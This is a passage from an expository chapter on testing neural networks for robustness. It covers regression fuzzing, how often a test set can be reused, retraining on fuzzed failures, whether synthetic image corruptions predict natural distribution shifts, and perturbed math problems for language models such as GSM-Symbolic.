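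The 60 new failures are regressions, meaning inputs the network used to handle correctly but no longer does. They matter even though the total number of failures fell, because users may have come to rely on the network in those conditions. A developer should check whether they share a feature, such as a particular kind of sign in the rain.

Some of these regressions are probably unrelated to the developers' change. D'Amour and colleagues found that two ResNet-50 copies with nearly identical accuracy gave different labels to 16 percent of unaltered photographs on average. In some of those cases, both labels were wrong. To see how many regressions come from the random seed alone, the team can retrain the old recipe with a new seed and count the regressions against the original network. If there are again about 60, the change to the recipe does not explain the number, though the new network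 still has those particular failures.

A random sample will also miss many regressions. DRFuzz, a regression fuzzer presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023, searches for them directly by comparing two versions of a network and generating inputs that expose faults the newer version has acquired. Its test criterion favours varied faulty behaviour to avoid collecting many copies of one fault. DRFuzz also uses a generative adversarial network to keep the inputs realistic.

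This is useful for debugging, but a long list of regressions doesn't mean that the new network is worse. The search looks only for inputs that the new network handles worse than the old one, and it will usually find some unless the two networks are identical. A tester who wants a balanced comparison can swap the two networks and search for improvements with the same budget.

### How often a test set can be reused

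The frozen set loses value each time developers learn something from it. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) worked out how fast this happens. Continuous integration is the common software practice of running automated tests whenever a programmer submits a change. Their system does the same for trained models. The user writes a condition such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one" or "the new model changes fewer than 10 percent of the old one's predictions", along with a permitted error and a required confidence level. The system calculates how many labelled test examples it needs.

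For a single model, the calculation uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. To measure an accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, the test set needs this many examples:

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the test set needs about 46,000 inputs. If the developers never see the results, 32 models can share one test set, and dividing δ by 32 keeps the overall chance of an error at 1 in 10,000. The test set then only has to grow to about 63,000 inputs.

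It has to be much larger if the developers see each result and can adapt the next model to it. Each result is a single pass or fail, so after 32 models there are 2³² possible histories, and each could lead the developers to a different model. The system guards against all of them by dividing δ by 2³² instead:

n = (32 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

This gives 156,955 examples for a permitted error of 1 point and 6,279 for an error of 5 points. Using a new test set for every model would require far more, about 2 million examples in total for the 1-point error. Renggli and colleagues also describe ways to reduce these numbers by up to a factor of 100 for some common conditions. After the agreed number of uses, the system raises an alarm to signal that a new test set is needed. The developers can then have the old one to work with.

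The same formulas apply to a failure rate on shifted images if the images are independent, but many mutants of one photograph are not. Mutated images keep the labels of the originals, so they need no new labelling, but if people have to check them for validity, the work is similar to labelling. The paper estimates that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day at two seconds per example.

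A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if developers learn nothing except pass or fail. If they inspect the 60 regressions one by one, they learn far more, and there are more than 2³² possible histories. Debugging and measurement therefore conflict if they use the same images. Renggli and colleagues distinguish an integration team, which owns the test set, from a development team, which submits models. A fuzz-testing team can do the same by keeping the individual results for the frozen set to itself and giving developers the failures from the fresh set, which it won't use again for measurement.

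*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes a companion system that measures overfitting during development. It reports that the system provides the same guarantees as resampling-based methods with test sets about a tenth of the size.

### Retraining on the failures

Vekariya and colleagues trained on the failing images from their FuzzInsight experiments. Average accuracy on held-out fuzzed images rose from 2.8 to 80.4 percent. The smallest gain was 61.5 percentage points, on images of house numbers. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average.

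The starting accuracy is close to zero because fuzzed images were included only if the original network misclassified them. Another network trained on the original data with a different random seed would probably classify some of these images correctly without training on fuzzed images, but the experiment did not include this comparison. Retraining helps less when the test images are not selected failures. It raised accuracy by only about 6 points when Gupta and colleagues tested on randomly fuzzed digits.

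Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found using one coverage criterion and tested it on held-out failures found using the others. But all the searches used the same kinds of mutation and started from the same seed images, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the seeds separate. A network could therefore train on a foggy version of a photograph and then be tested on a foggier or blurred version of the same one. The result shows that networks can learn to handle a given set of mutations, but it doesn't distinguish this from learning the particular photographs, and it provides no evidence about other mutations.

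The small loss on the original test set has a related problem. The seeds were themselves test images, although the paper treats the set as independent because no unaltered test image went into retraining. On CIFAR-100, the fuzzer started from the 7,400 test photographs that the network had labelled correctly, and with the paper's own selection strategy nearly all of them produced at least one failure. Retraining on these altered copies, with their correct labels, would help to prevent losses on the original photographs.

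It can't fully explain the improvement on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the original test set rose by about 3.6 points. The network already got all 7,400 seeds right, so any gain had to come from the other 2,600 photographs, which the fuzzer never used. At least 360 of those must have changed from wrong to right, which is real generalisation to ordinary photographs. But the seeds also gave the network up to 7,400 photographs that were not among its 40,000 training images, and adding them unaltered might have helped too. A comparison run with those photographs and no fuzzing would show whether the fuzzing itself contributed.

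Seed variety mattered more than the coverage criterion. Retraining on failures found with TensorFuzz's selection strategy, which keeps mutating a few seeds, reduced accuracy on the original test images by 21 points on average and by 43 on CIFAR-100. The 0.37-point figure evidently excludes those runs. The gain on held-out CIFAR-100 failures was also about 60 points smaller with TensorFuzz's strategy than with the paper's own strategy.

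### Whether a repair carries over to other corruptions

Retraining a network on foggy and blurred images may not make it robust to other distortions. *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested this by training classifiers directly on distorted images. The classifiers beat people on the exact distortion used in training but did extremely poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though both look grainy to people.

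That result was too pessimistic as a general rule. *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (Rusak et al., 2020) reported that training with Gaussian noise of a carefully tuned strength also improved performance on many corruptions absent from training. Some repairs therefore do carry over.

In *On Interaction Between Data Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Image Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie used a trained network's activations to measure how similar altered training images were to various test corruptions. Training on the altered images improved performance on a corruption more when the two were similar. The researchers then built a new set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did noticeably worse on the new set, so part of the earlier progress had come from the resemblance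 between the training alterations and ImageNet-C.

*Fuzz Testing Based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents SENSEI, which provides the strongest evidence for fuzzing during training. Data augmentation normally alters each training image at random. SENSEI instead uses a genetic search to find an altered version that the network currently handles badly, and trains on that. It improved accuracy on altered images for all 15 networks tested, by 5.5 percent on average over the best earlier method. A variant that skipped images the network already handled well cut training time by a quarter. Because SENSEI mutates training images rather than test images, it avoids the overlap in FuzzInsight's experiment. However, its test images underwent the same kinds of transformation as its training images, so the results measure how efficiently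 networks learn known transformations, not how well they handle new ones.

To measure transfer, a tester has to keep the seed images and some entire families of mutations out of training. New mutants of old seeds test very little. New seeds with familiar mutations show whether the network has learned to handle those mutations on any photograph, and new seeds with unfamiliar mutations show whether the benefit extends to other mutations. A team that retrains on fog and blur could reserve snow and pixelation for testing and report their failure rates separately. Once the team trains on snow as well, the failure rate on snowy images no longer measures how the network handles shifts it hasn't seen.

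## Whether generated shifts predict real ones

Holding back whole families of mutations shows how a network handles unfamiliar alterations, but the test images are still altered copies of old photographs. Inputs in actual use may differ from the training data in ways that nobody programmed, such as coming from a new camera, country or hospital. To find out whether generated shifts predict failures on such inputs, researchers run the same group of models on both kinds of image and compare the results.

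*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a natural shift as one consisting of unmodified images, and a synthetic shift as one made by altering existing images to test robustness. By that definition, the usual fuzz-test mutations produce synthetic shifts, whether they add pixel noise or simulated snow.

### Effective robustness

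Like the mCE on ImageNet-C, accuracy under shift favours models that are better on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness, the accuracy a model achieves beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the prediction. To obtain it, the researchers plot many standard models, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and accuracy under shift on the other, and fit a line. They first put both accuracies on a logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0 and 100 percent:

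logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that two standard classifiers score 60 and 80 percent on ordinary photographs and 45 and 68 percent on shifted ones (the values are invented, and a real fit would use dozens of models). On the logit scale, these pairs become (0.41, −0.20) and (1.39, 0.75). A new classifier scores 90 percent on ordinary photographs, which has a logit of 2.20. The line through the first two points predicts a shifted logit of 1.54, or 82.4 percent. If the classifier actually scores 83 percent under shift, its effective robustness is 0.6 percentage points. A line through the untransformed percentages would have predicted 79.5 percent, making the effective robustness 3.5 points.

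One real example is ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Standard models lose accuracy on it even though the two sets look alike. NoisyStudent, a model trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the fitted line, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

High effective robustness doesn't guarantee a better model. Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when developers add a protective technique to a model. One such technique is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. On a set of video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. On average, they were more accurate under shift than their low ordinary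 accuracy predicted, but less accurate than the same models without the technique.

### 204 classifiers and seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of image corruption, images repainted in other styles, and adversarial attacks. The seven natural shifts included photos of household objects in varied scenes, neighbouring frames from videos, and ImageNetV2. Of the classifiers, 78 were standard models and 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness.

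Robustness to synthetic shifts transferred poorly to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between average accuracy on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so accuracy on corrupted images accounted for only about 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in effective robustness. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, were more closely related to the natural shifts, but training on them did not give models substantial effective robustness to those shifts.

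Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the most successful approach, but it was still unreliable. One model trained on about 1 billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, whereas another, trained on the same 300 million images as NoisyStudent, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

These results are strong evidence against using an average over many corruptions as a general robustness score, but weaker evidence that a particular mutation fails to predict a similar natural shift. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs rather than foggy or blurred ones, so there was little reason to expect accuracy under fog or blur to predict accuracy on it. There was also little difference to predict, since the best of the accurate models exceeded the line by only about 2 points.

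ImageNet-A, one of the natural test sets, resembles a fuzzer's output because researchers built it by keeping only unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A collection of one network's failures can therefore be very hard for that network and weaker models but much easier for slightly better ones. A team that keeps old fuzzing failures as a permanent test set should expect similarly rapid improvement on it, which would greatly overstate progress on other images.

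### Real blur and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that synthetic tests are a poor guide to natural shifts. They note that later work found a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built, and correcting for it reduced the typical accuracy loss from 11–14 percent to 3.6 percent. They also collected new natural test sets, each with a more specific kind of shift.

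The most direct comparison uses 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when people uploaded them to Flickr. The table compares error rates on these photographs with the average error rate over four synthetic blurs from ImageNet-C. AugMix and DeepAugment are training methods that distort the training images in varied ways, without using any of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

| Network | Ordinary images (% wrong) | Synthetic blur (% wrong) | Real blur (% wrong) |
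|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| With both | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| With adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Hendrycks and colleagues report performance on both synthetic and real blur for ten networks, and the correlation between the two is about 0.87. It rises to about 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, so the relationship does not depend on that one extreme case. Accuracy on ordinary images does not explain the gain from using both training methods, because the network trained with both was slightly worse on those images than the plain ResNet-50.

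The synthetic test predicted the ranking much better than it predicted the size of the improvement. The two methods together reduced errors by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur.

The same training methods also helped with ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and cartoons. Together they reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9 to 53.2 percent. Taori and colleagues also analysed this set and found that the combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The two groups therefore agree that some synthetic alterations help with some natural shifts.

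But the benefit did not extend to changes in geography. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from North American street photographs. The standard network got 27.2 percent wrong on similar photographs, 28.6 percent on those from an older camera and 56.7 percent on shopfronts in France. AugMix lowered the error rate in France only to 55.4 percent. Blur and noise change a photograph's texture, whereas a French pharmacy may have a different design and sign. A fuzz test without mutations of that kind is little help in predicting errors on French photographs.

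### Simulated and real weather

Testers of driving software often simulate weather because recording roads in every condition is slow and expensive. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated with real weather for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images altered with 15 synthetic corruptions, each at the middle of five severity levels, and on real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

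They measured accuracy by the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes. The correlation between the models' average score on all the corruptions and their score on the real scenes was 0.759. The match between individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
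| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow was a good predictor even though it did not look much like real snow. Simulated fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog, and frost did better, although it only overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice. A mutation's name and appearance therefore don't reliably show how well it predicts real performance. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter rather than darker.

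Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models and can remove the need to collect real-world images. That conclusion is too strong for fog and night, where the correlations account for only about 12 and 7 percent of the variation. The correlations also use raw scores rather than effective robustness, so part of the overall correlation of 0.759 may arise because models with better ordinary performance did better on both tests. Even a perfect correlation would only rank the models, since it would still be 1 if every model failed three times as often in real snow as in simulated snow.

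### When ordinary accuracy predicts the result

If ordinary accuracy already predicts how models rank under a real shift, a fuzz test can add little to the ranking. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets. For many shifts, the models lay almost exactly on a line after the accuracies were rescaled with a function similar to the logit. The table gives R², the share of variation that the line accounts for.

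| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

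Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data generally moved it along the line rather than above it. Training on a different dataset first sometimes changed the relationship, as it did for the wildlife cameras.

A simple theoretical case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that there are two classes, that the inputs of each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If each class's average lies a distance m from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Now let a shift multiply the class averages by α, move them a little in a random direction and multiply the spread by γ. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary, so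 that movement hardly matters. The new accuracy is about Φ(αm/γσ), and therefore:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, for example, the shift lowers one classifier's accuracy from 95 to 87.5 percent and another's from 99 to 94.8 percent, so the second is still more accurate.

The result holds only if the shift is independent of the models. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A guided fuzzer does something similar when it uses a network's outputs or internal values to select inputs. Its failure rates may therefore depart from the line for a reason that does not apply to shifts caused by weather or a new camera.

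A synthetic test's results can depart from the line without being more informative about real shifts. When the researchers added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise correlated across pixels in the same way as the images. Independent pixel noise, a common fuzzing mutation, ranked the models differently from ordinary accuracy, but that difference is useful only if the models will encounter similar noise in use.

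The line is also less helpful for choosing between models with similar ordinary accuracy. It fits well partly because the models cover a wide range of accuracies. If two candidates for release have the same ordinary accuracy, the line predicts the same result for both. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed had similar ordinary accuracy, but their failure rates on pixelated photographs varied considerably. A fuzz test can help to choose between such models if its mutations resemble the shift they meet in use.

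### When the relationship weakens or reverses

A network can even have better ordinary accuracy than another but worse accuracy under shift. For example, two networks might be trained to classify animals using photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. One that uses only the background could be right on 95 percent of similar photographs but 50 percent of those with random backgrounds, while one that uses the animals could be right on 90 percent of both. Blurring the photographs might not reveal the first network's problem, since blurred grass is still green, but a mutation that swaps the background would.

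*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduces CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set of natural, correctly labelled images chosen because models with better ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on them. For many standard models, an increase in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 60 to 80 percent went with a fall of about 20 percent on this set. Because the images were chosen to produce this reversal, the result proves that such images exist but not that a user would often encounter a collection of them.

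*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found less artificial cases of inverse correlation in earlier publications, often where the original researchers had not drawn attention to them. Severe shifts were more likely to produce an inverse correlation. In one set of question-answering experiments with milder shifts, the usual positive correlation returned. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, is enough to cause the inverse correlation. They proved a lower bound on linear classifiers' error under shift when both are present.

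A fuzz test could be most valuable in these exceptions, because a developer relying on ordinary accuracy would choose the wrong model. But the test needs a mutation that disrupts the misleading feature. Without one, it may favour the same model as the ordinary test set and make the wrong choice look better supported.

### Corruptions that models have already seen

Most of these comparisons used models trained on curated collections such as ImageNet. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web images, because many of these corruptions already appear in those images.

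Researchers designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The test set applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, which gives about 131,000 images. The Fréchet inception distance from LAION, a large web collection, was about 70 for the new set and 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that the new distortions are less familiar.

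Models also do worse on the new set, but this is weaker evidence that the set is unfamiliar to them. Li and colleagues tuned the distortions so that, at the highest strength, either people or a particular vision model would do no better than chance. With 16 classes, random guessing is wrong about 94 percent of the time, so the failure rate at that strength partly reflects the tuning.

They also checked that the distorted images still contained the information needed for a correct answer. After training on the six distortions, one large model's accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on photographs covered with stickers. So at least 35.4 percentage points of the original failure rate on mosaics, and 42.8 on stickered photographs, came from the model rather than from unreadable images.

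In laboratory tests with 19 people, the best of 58 models matched or outperformed the best human observer on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. People had been far ahead in about 2018. The models' improvement complicates using human judgement to filter generated images, because a tester who removes every image that people cannot recognise would discard some that a good model labels correctly.

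Unfamiliar distortions are better for testing generalisation but may be worse for predicting failures in use, because few users will take pictures with distortions such as a mosaic of other images over a dog. Li and colleagues show that scores on their test set vary more between models than scores on older sets do, which makes it easier to tell models apart. This doesn't establish whether the same models would do best in real conditions such as a snowstorm.

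Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested several models that connect images with text. A version of CLIP designed for robustness scored only 34.17 percent on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2 did better in nearly all the tests, which the paper tentatively attributes to SigLIP2's training data. These results agree with the 2020 finding that a robustness technique may not help with natural images, while more varied training data often does.

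*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports a more favourable case. Its method adjusts CLIP during use, based on incoming unlabelled images. The paper tests it on synthetic corruptions and then on four natural test sets, where it beats the strongest earlier method by 0.7 to 1.7 points. These are differences in accuracy rather than effective robustness, so they do not show how much of the gain ordinary accuracy would have predicted.

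Fuzzing studies often don't test whether results on generated shifts hold for real ones. Vekariya and colleagues define "generalization robustness" as the improvement on held-out fuzzed images, without requiring any improvement on naturally collected images. Their mutations include fog, rain and motion blur, chosen to approximate conditions on the road.

### From wrong predictions to system failures

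A driving system acts on many predictions in succession, so even an accurate failure rate for single images does not show how often the car makes a dangerous mistake.

Suppose a network misses a stop sign in 10 percent of images, and the car brakes if the network detects the sign in at least three of five images. If the errors are independent, the car fails to brake about 0.9 percent of the time. If fog makes the network fail on either all five images or none, the car fails to brake 10 percent of the time. The failure rate per image is the same, but the car fails to brake about twelve times as often in the second case. A fuzz test that draws single images from different scenes cannot distinguish these cases.

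Small errors can also cause a system failure when every individual prediction passes. For example, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is travelling at 54 km/h. If the network turns the front wheels 5 degrees too far for one-thirtieth of a second, the car's direction changes by less than 1 degree, and the next prediction can correct it. If the network instead keeps the wheels half a degree too far to one side, the car moves about 1.75 metres sideways, half the width of a typical lane, in just over two seconds. A test that allows errors of up to 2 degrees per image would record a failure only in the first case.

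A closed-loop simulator, in which each steering command affects the next camera image, can capture both effects. DeepHyperion's lane-keeping test used one. But a simulator's images may lack the glare and dirt of a real camera, and its tyres, brakes and delays may not match those of the car. To find out how well the results carry over to the real car, a tester would have to drive the same manoeuvres in the simulator and on a track, then compare both where failures occur and how many there are. The comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues covers only part of this, because they tested pixel labels on recorded images and no car responded to the predictions.

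### New hospitals and failures in use

Medical images provide one of the clearest examples of high accuracy on ordinary test data not guaranteeing high accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained networks to recognise breast-cancer tissue in microscope images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. The shift came largely from differences in how the hospitals stained and photographed the tissue. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent.

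The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone did not explain it. Training on strongly altered images reduced the variation substantially but did not eliminate it. This suggests that generated changes can cover part of the difference between hospitals. A fuzz test that varied stain colour might have exposed some of the weak models beforehand, but the experiment did not test this.

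These were research models, but similar problems have occurred in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite classifiers that detected diabetic eye disease well in the laboratory but did worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the field. Such cases show that shifts can matter in use, but not that a failure rate from fuzzing would have predicted the loss of accuracy.

The large studies described here, by Taori, Hendrycks, Miller, Agnihotri and their colleagues, all compare results on one labelled collection of images with results on another. None compares a fuzz test's failure rate before release with the failures recorded afterwards. The studies therefore give some evidence that certain generated shifts predict certain natural ones, but they don't directly measure how well a fuzz test predicts failures in service.

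To make that measurement, a developer would need to run the same fuzz test on several released versions and have people label a random sample of the inputs each version received in use. User complaints would not be enough, because users do not notice every wrong answer. The operational profile may also change between releases, so the developer would have to compare the versions on similar inputs. With only five versions, the correlation between the two failure rates would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the developer had already rejected every version that did badly in the fuzz test, the remaining ones would have similar fuzz-test failure rates, and any relationship would be even harder to detect.

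## Varied prompts and rare failures in language models

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A fuzz test of such a model follows the same loop as a test of an image classifier, but the mutations are changes to the text. Consider this school problem: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so how many does he have? The answer is 190, and a tester can vary the problem in several ways:

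- **Rewording:** ask for the total in a different sentence.
- **Changed names and numbers:** replace Oliver with Mia, or 44 with 37.
- **Irrelevant additions:** mention that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average.
- **New scenarios:** have another language model write a different situation altogether, such as a customer asking a shop's chatbot for a refund that the rules forbid.

Testers can darken an image slightly without changing its correct label, but text has no equivalent edit. Adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged, so limiting the number of changed words does little to ensure that the correct answer stays the same.

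The oracle depends on the task. For the kiwi problem, a program can calculate the new answer from the new numbers and compare it with the model's. When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can use a metamorphic relation, such as requiring the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. Neither method works well for the refund request, which has many acceptable replies, so testers often use another language model to judge the reply.

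### How a judge's mistakes distort a low failure rate

Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and a the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The test then reports:

reported rate = s × f + a × (1 − f)

Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies. If the model fails on 20 percent of prompts, the reported rate is 18.8 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the model fails on 0.1 percent, the reported rate is 1.09 percent, about eleven times too high, and 92 percent of the flagged replies are acceptable. A model that fails on 0.01 percent would get a reported rate of 1.01 percent, and a test of 10,000 prompts could not detect this tenfold improvement.

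In principle, the tester can solve the equation for the true rate:

f = (reported rate − a) / (s − a)

This correction only works if the tester knows very precisely how often the judge flags acceptable replies (*a*). If the judge flags five of 500 replies that people found acceptable, the 95 percent confidence interval for *a* runs from about 0.4 to 2.3 percent. With a reported rate of 1.09 percent, the corrected failure rate could be between zero and about 0.7 percent.

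It is usually better for people to read every flagged reply. In 10,000 prompts, the judge would flag about 109 replies, of which 9 would be real failures. It would also miss about one failure, which is much harder to find. If people read 300 unflagged replies and find no failures, they can conclude from the 3/n bound only that fewer than about 1 percent of unflagged replies are failures, and that limit is ten times the model's overall failure rate. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the tested model, especially if both were trained on similar text.

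### Mathematics problems from templates

School mathematics problems can be scored without a judge. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a popular public collection of more than 8,000 school problems, by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 versions of each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. As a check, they read ten versions of every template and re-examined any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

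They tested 25 models on these sets and on harder ones with extra clauses. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, like the one about small kiwis. The table shows error rates for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 13.0 | 20.9 | 58.2 | 77.7 |
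| Phi-3.5-mini | 12.0 | 17.9 | 55.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 26.0 | 25.4 | 71.7 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 36.9 |
| o1-preview | 4.0 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 22.6 |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, especially new numbers. The irrelevant remarks caused by far the most errors. On the kiwi problem, for example, o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for their view that these models imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

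Some columns support that view less than others. Adding two clauses to a question makes it harder, so more errors are unsurprising. Changing the names and numbers is a fairer test because it is supposed to leave the difficulty unchanged, but it increased errors only slightly for many models.

### Statistical objections

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that most of those small increases could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 scores on new versions differed from the score on the originals, which they treated as a fixed number even though it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 12 of those questions wrong, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 6 to 18 percent, which just includes its 17.9 percent failure rate on the new versions.

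The variation between the 50 sets, which the original paper calls surprising, is about what chance would produce. For a model that is right 82.1 percent of the time, scores on random sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The standard deviation of Phi-3.5-mini's scores was 3.4 points.

ICLR Blogposts used a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores and found that 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions, 1 did significantly better and 21 showed no significant difference. One of the three declines and the only improvement are doubtful, because the table in *GSM-Symbolic* may contain copying errors. It lists identical scores on the new questions for the base and instruction-tuned Gemma-7b models, and likewise for the two Llama3-8b models, although scores on the original questions differ by 17 points between the Gemma models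 and 13 points between the Llama models.

The new versions may also be harder. The original question behind *GSM-Symbolic*'s example template was about 62 toys, but the template generates totals between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts measured how often two of the models made mistakes in plain addition and estimated the effect on this template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three sums right was 82.1 percent with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, though one template may not represent the other 99.

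In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but argue that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, and they resampled whole templates to measure the uncertainty. Performance changed significantly for eight models, but for four of those the change was no longer significant when they also accounted for the size of the numbers.

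The remaining effects seemed to have several causes. The small model phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

The objections defeat the general claim that changed numbers expose a lack of reasoning, but they don't show that changed numbers are harmless. With 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. If there were no effect, about 1 model in 20 would show a significant result by chance, rather than 8. Irrelevant remarks also cause far too many errors to be explained by chance, and ICLR Blogposts found that the effect was significant for every model.

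### Irrelevant remarks and newer models

The models in *GSM-Symbolic* date from 2024 or earlier. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, never released GSM-NoOp, so the new test used remarks that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 questions. At first the results looked similar to the original ones, with large increases in errors.

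Many of the remarks were ambiguous, however. In a question about a basketball player's points, the remark was that officials had later reviewed three of his baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a reasonable person might well change the total. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the remarks and rated only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the remarks raised the failure rate by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

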